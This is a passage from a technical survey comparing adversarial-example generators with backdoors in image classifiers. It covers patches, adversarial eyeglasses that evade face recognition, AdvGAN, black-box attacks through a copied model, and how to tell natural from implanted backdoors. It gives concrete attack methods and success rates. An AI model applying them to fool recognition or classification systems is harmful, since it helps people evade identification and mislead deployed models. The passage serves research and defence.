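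Going through the images in a different order produced a different pattern for the same network. The similarity between any two of five such patterns was at most 0.1, where 1 means identical. A clean model can therefore have a family of patterns that mislead it, much as a backdoored model responds to a family of triggers.

A pattern made for one network also changed 39% to 74% of labels on another, so an attacker could change many of a model's labels without having seen the model.

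### Averaging over camera angles and places

Expectation over Transformation, the method by Athalye and colleagues that inspired the simulated camera changes of Xue and colleagues, makes an adversarial example survive changes to the input. It starts with an image or the surface colours of a 3D object, a target label and a distribution of changes. It then searches for an altered version $x'$ that maximises

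$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\log P(t\mid c(x'))-\lambda\,d(c(x'),c(x))\big],$$

where $P$ is the probability the frozen classifier gives the target label and $d$ measures the visible difference. Measuring this difference after the change $c$ matters for 3D objects, because what counts is how the object looks to the camera.

The search requires calculating how each colour on the object affects the classifier's output. For a fixed pose and lighting, a simple renderer computes every pixel as a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the search can trace the effect back through the renderer. The search samples new poses at each step.

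In two dimensions, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet images and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. The classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time on average, compared with 0.01% for the unaltered images. Their method averages over random changes, as did the training that repaired the BadNets patch, but it adjusts the image's pixels instead of the network's weights.

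In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) averaged over background images and locations as well. They trained a patch to make five ImageNet classifiers classify an image as "toaster" wherever the patch appeared in it, with no limit on how conspicuous it could be. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

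To someone using the classifier, this patch behaves like a BadNets trigger, although nobody tampered with the model. It works because the optimised pattern is more conspicuous to the network than real objects. Brown and colleagues used a picture of an actual toaster as a control, and it was much less effective.

The researchers also trained a patch on four of the classifiers and tested it on the fifth, where it worked reliably only when it was fairly large. The printed patch had some effect on a commercial recognition app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They recommend keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright, so it tolerates only a limited range of angles.

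### Eyeglasses from a generator

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, wanted patterns that a person could wear without attracting attention. Their generator turns 25 random numbers into a colour pattern for the frame of a pair of glasses. A discriminator $D$ compares the patterns with real designs, while a frozen face recognition network judges whether they work. In outline, the generator $g$ minimises

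$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(g(z)))\big]-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[S(x+g(z))\big],$$

where $S$ is high when the network makes the mistake the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ balances realism against success. The researchers also simulated head movements and lighting during training.

Three of them then wore printed versions in front of a camera while moving their heads, and they tested the video frames on four networks. On average, the networks failed to recognise the wearer in 97% of frames, compared with 67% for an earlier method that adjusted the colours directly. When the goal was to pass as a specific other person, the printed versions succeeded in 68% of frames on average, compared with 31% for the earlier method.

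The 68% figure is an average of results ranging from 3% to 100%, and it excludes targets that Sharif and colleagues abandoned. In eight of the 12 cases, they abandoned at least one randomly chosen target before finding one that worked. They tried 22 targets in all, and if the ten abandoned ones counted as complete failures, the average would be about 37%.

Ordinary glasses were much less effective. When the researchers digitally added frames from a generator trained only for realism, the networks mistook the wearer for someone else in 3% to 22% of trials and for a chosen person in at most about 1%. A backdoor attacker doesn't need special frames. In experiments by Wenger and colleagues, real sunglasses worked as a trigger.

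Simulated lighting seems to have mattered as much here as it did for physical triggers. Under varied lighting, one wearer avoided recognition an average of 88% of the time with the simulation and 40% without it. The test was small, and the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Generators that read noise

*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) describes the closest adversarial counterpart to BaN, a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a faint pattern meant to work on any image. The target classifier stays frozen while the generator trains, and the loss rewards wrong answers and penalises large patterns.

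On CIFAR-10, the patterns raised the error rates of three networks to between 66.6% and 85.1%. These rates include the 5% to 9% of images that the networks misclassified without the patterns. Patterns made for VGG-19 caused an error rate of 61.2% on ResNet-101, slightly below the 66.6% on VGG-19.

Neither BaN's loss nor this one rewards variety. The generator still learned to produce different patterns, although they shared much of their structure. A generator that always received the same random numbers did about equally well, with an error rate of 66.1% on VGG-19, so variety barely weakened the attack. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a later generator by Mopuri and colleagues that adds an explicit diversity objective, as the Input-Aware backdoor does.

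### Generators that read the image

The generator by Poursaeed and colleagues takes as input either a fixed noise pattern or the image it will alter. In both versions, a scaling step keeps the output within the permitted size, and the training loss comes from the frozen classifier. Using the image as input made attacks aimed at a particular label much more successful. With a limit of 10 brightness steps and ten randomly chosen target labels, patterns computed from each image worked 89.1% of the time on average, compared with 52.0% for one pattern applied to all images.

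How well a pattern transferred depended on the two networks involved. In tests of universal patterns that only had to change the label, a pattern made for VGG-19 worked on 88.0% of images with VGG-16, a similar network, but on 49.0% with ResNet-152. A pattern made for ResNet-152 worked on only about 31% of images with either VGG network.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator to a generator that reads the image. Their method, AdvGAN, combines three losses:

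$$L=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_w(x+g(x)),t)\big]+\alpha L_{\text{GAN}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\|g(x)\|_2-b)\big].$$

The first loss term makes the frozen classifier give the target label, $L_{\text{GAN}}$ makes the altered images resemble real ones, and the last term penalises changes larger than a limit $b$. On handwritten digits, the full method succeeded on 98.3% of images, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator. Poursaeed and colleagues had tried a discriminator but got worse results with it, so its benefit seems to depend on the rest of the method.

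The main advantage of such generators is speed. Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, whereas a method that optimises each image separately took more than three hours. This comparison excludes the time needed to train the generator. After training, the attacker also no longer needs access to the classifier.

AdvGAN can also attack a model whose weights are secret. The attacker queries the model, trains a copy to reproduce its outputs and trains the generator against the copy. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded on 10.3% of images for one network and 13.3% for another. When Xiao and colleagues kept updating the copy with the real model's outputs on the generated images, the rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8%. This training changes the generator and the copy but not the model under attack, whereas training a learned backdoor changes both the generator and the model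 under attack.

### When the classifier trains against the generator

A defender can also train both sets of weights, with opposite goals:

$$\min_w\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),z}\big[\ell\big(f_w(T_\theta(x,z)),\,y\big)\big].$$

A generator of adversarial examples looks for patterns that cause mistakes, while the classifier learns to give the correct label $y$ despite them. In a learned backdoor, by contrast, both networks lower the same loss. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) study the contest between generator and classifier from the attacker's side in *Adversarial Example Games*. They prove that it has an equilibrium, and that the best generator can produce examples that attack any classifier in a given class, such as all networks with the same architecture.

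*Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) describes defences based on the same contest, and others that learn a distribution of harmful patterns and then use it to protect the model. MESA applies a similar idea to backdoors. Training on a few known patterns is less effective. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images containing ten of their patterns, a new pattern computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%.

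### The two kinds of generator compared

The table compares adversarial generators with learned backdoors. Its row on ordinary objects also draws on the physical backdoors described earlier, most of which need no generator.

| | Adversarial examples | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's weights, its answers to queries, or a similar model | Control of training, or a way to supply training data or edit weights |
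| Can the pattern be an ordinary object? | Rarely, since the search determines the pattern | Yes, for example sunglasses or a mug |
| What the generator reads | Noise, a fixed pattern or the image | Noise, the image or the chosen label |
| Transfer to other models | Partial, e.g. 39–74% for universal perturbations | Only to models that also learn the backdoor, for example from the same poisoned data |
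| Cost of use | A new search for each image, or one quick run of a trained generator | One quick run of the generator, or none for an object |

An adversarial pattern transfers because separately trained models have similar weaknesses, while a trigger transfers when the attacker can influence the other model's training. For example, Marksman used its frozen generator to poison training data for new classifiers.

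### Natural backdoors in clean models

Some researchers use the word "backdoor" even when nobody planted one. Tao and colleagues use the term "natural backdoor" for a small pattern that reliably changes a clean model's answer. They attribute such patterns to biases in the training data. For example, if one person in a face recognition data set always wears the same unusual glasses, the model may learn to identify that person by the glasses and mistake anyone else who wears them for that person.

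Tao and colleagues searched for a pattern that would make a normally trained ImageNet model classify sea turtles as kangaroos. Their pattern changed 822 pixels, less than 2% of the picture, and worked on 70% of new turtle images. Neural Cleanse found a pattern that changed 27,000 pixels and worked on 28%. A universal perturbation changed about 50,000 pixels and worked on 2%. A poor search can therefore miss natural backdoors in a clean model.

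These patterns turn one class into another, so they are narrower than an implanted trigger that works on every image. The toaster patch is closer to such a trigger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations pushed most images towards a few "dominant" labels, which they suspect occupy large regions of the space of possible images. A scanner that looks for one label that is unusually easy to reach could wrongly flag a dominant label as an attacker's target.

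### Evidence that a pattern uses an implanted backdoor

Testing a pattern on clean models, as Gu and colleagues did with the yellow square, can reveal an ordinary weakness if the pattern also works on them. If the pattern fails on them, that is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because adversarial patterns often fail on models they were not made for.

Researchers can avoid this problem by repeating the whole search on each clean model, with the same limits on pattern size and computing time. If the suspect model has an implanted backdoor, the search should find smaller or more successful patterns on it than on any of the clean models. In a laboratory, researchers can also train two models from the same starting weights, one with the poisoned examples and one without.

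Some results from Abad and colleagues suggest that implanted backdoors affect such searches. They ran an ordinary adversarial search towards the attacker's label on four backdoored Tiny ImageNet models, with a limit of 8 brightness steps. The search succeeded on 91.5% of images for the faint overlay, 50.6% for WaNet, 34.5% for BadNets and 10.7% for Input-Aware. The models had the same architecture, data set and target label, so the type of backdoor may explain the differences, though chance variation between training runs could also contribute. Without a clean model for comparison, it is unclear which rates are unusually high.

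Switching off internal units that respond to the original trigger would give more direct evidence. If the original trigger and the new pattern both stop working, while the model still recognises genuine images of the target class, the two patterns probably use the same mechanism. The units should lie well before the final layer, because all inputs that receive the target label will look similar at that layer.

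### Whether the difference matters to a defender

Tao and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit natural backdoors just like injected ones. A pair of glasses that gets a stranger past a face recognition system is dangerous whether or not anyone planted the backdoor. On this view, a defender should look for any small, reliable pattern and train the model to resist it. Abad and colleagues similarly want defences to address the region inside the network that produces the attacker's label, rather than one known trigger.

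The cause of a backdoor matters when the defender decides what to do about the model. An implanted backdoor means someone tampered with the data, the training or the weights, so other models from the same supplier may also be compromised. Retraining from scratch on trusted data should remove it. But if a natural backdoor comes from a bias in that data, retraining could recreate it, and the defender would have to correct the data instead.

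Hiding a model's weights and limiting queries make it harder to search for natural weaknesses, but they don't hinder an attacker who already knows the trigger of a planted backdoor.

Natural backdoors can also make a scanner's results misleading. Suppose that 1% of models contain an implanted backdoor, and that a scanner flags 95% of those but also flags 5% of clean models because of natural patterns. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 95 with an implanted backdoor and 495 without one, so only about 16% of the flagged models would have been tampered with. The others might still need repair, but it would be a mistake to accuse their suppliers of tampering.
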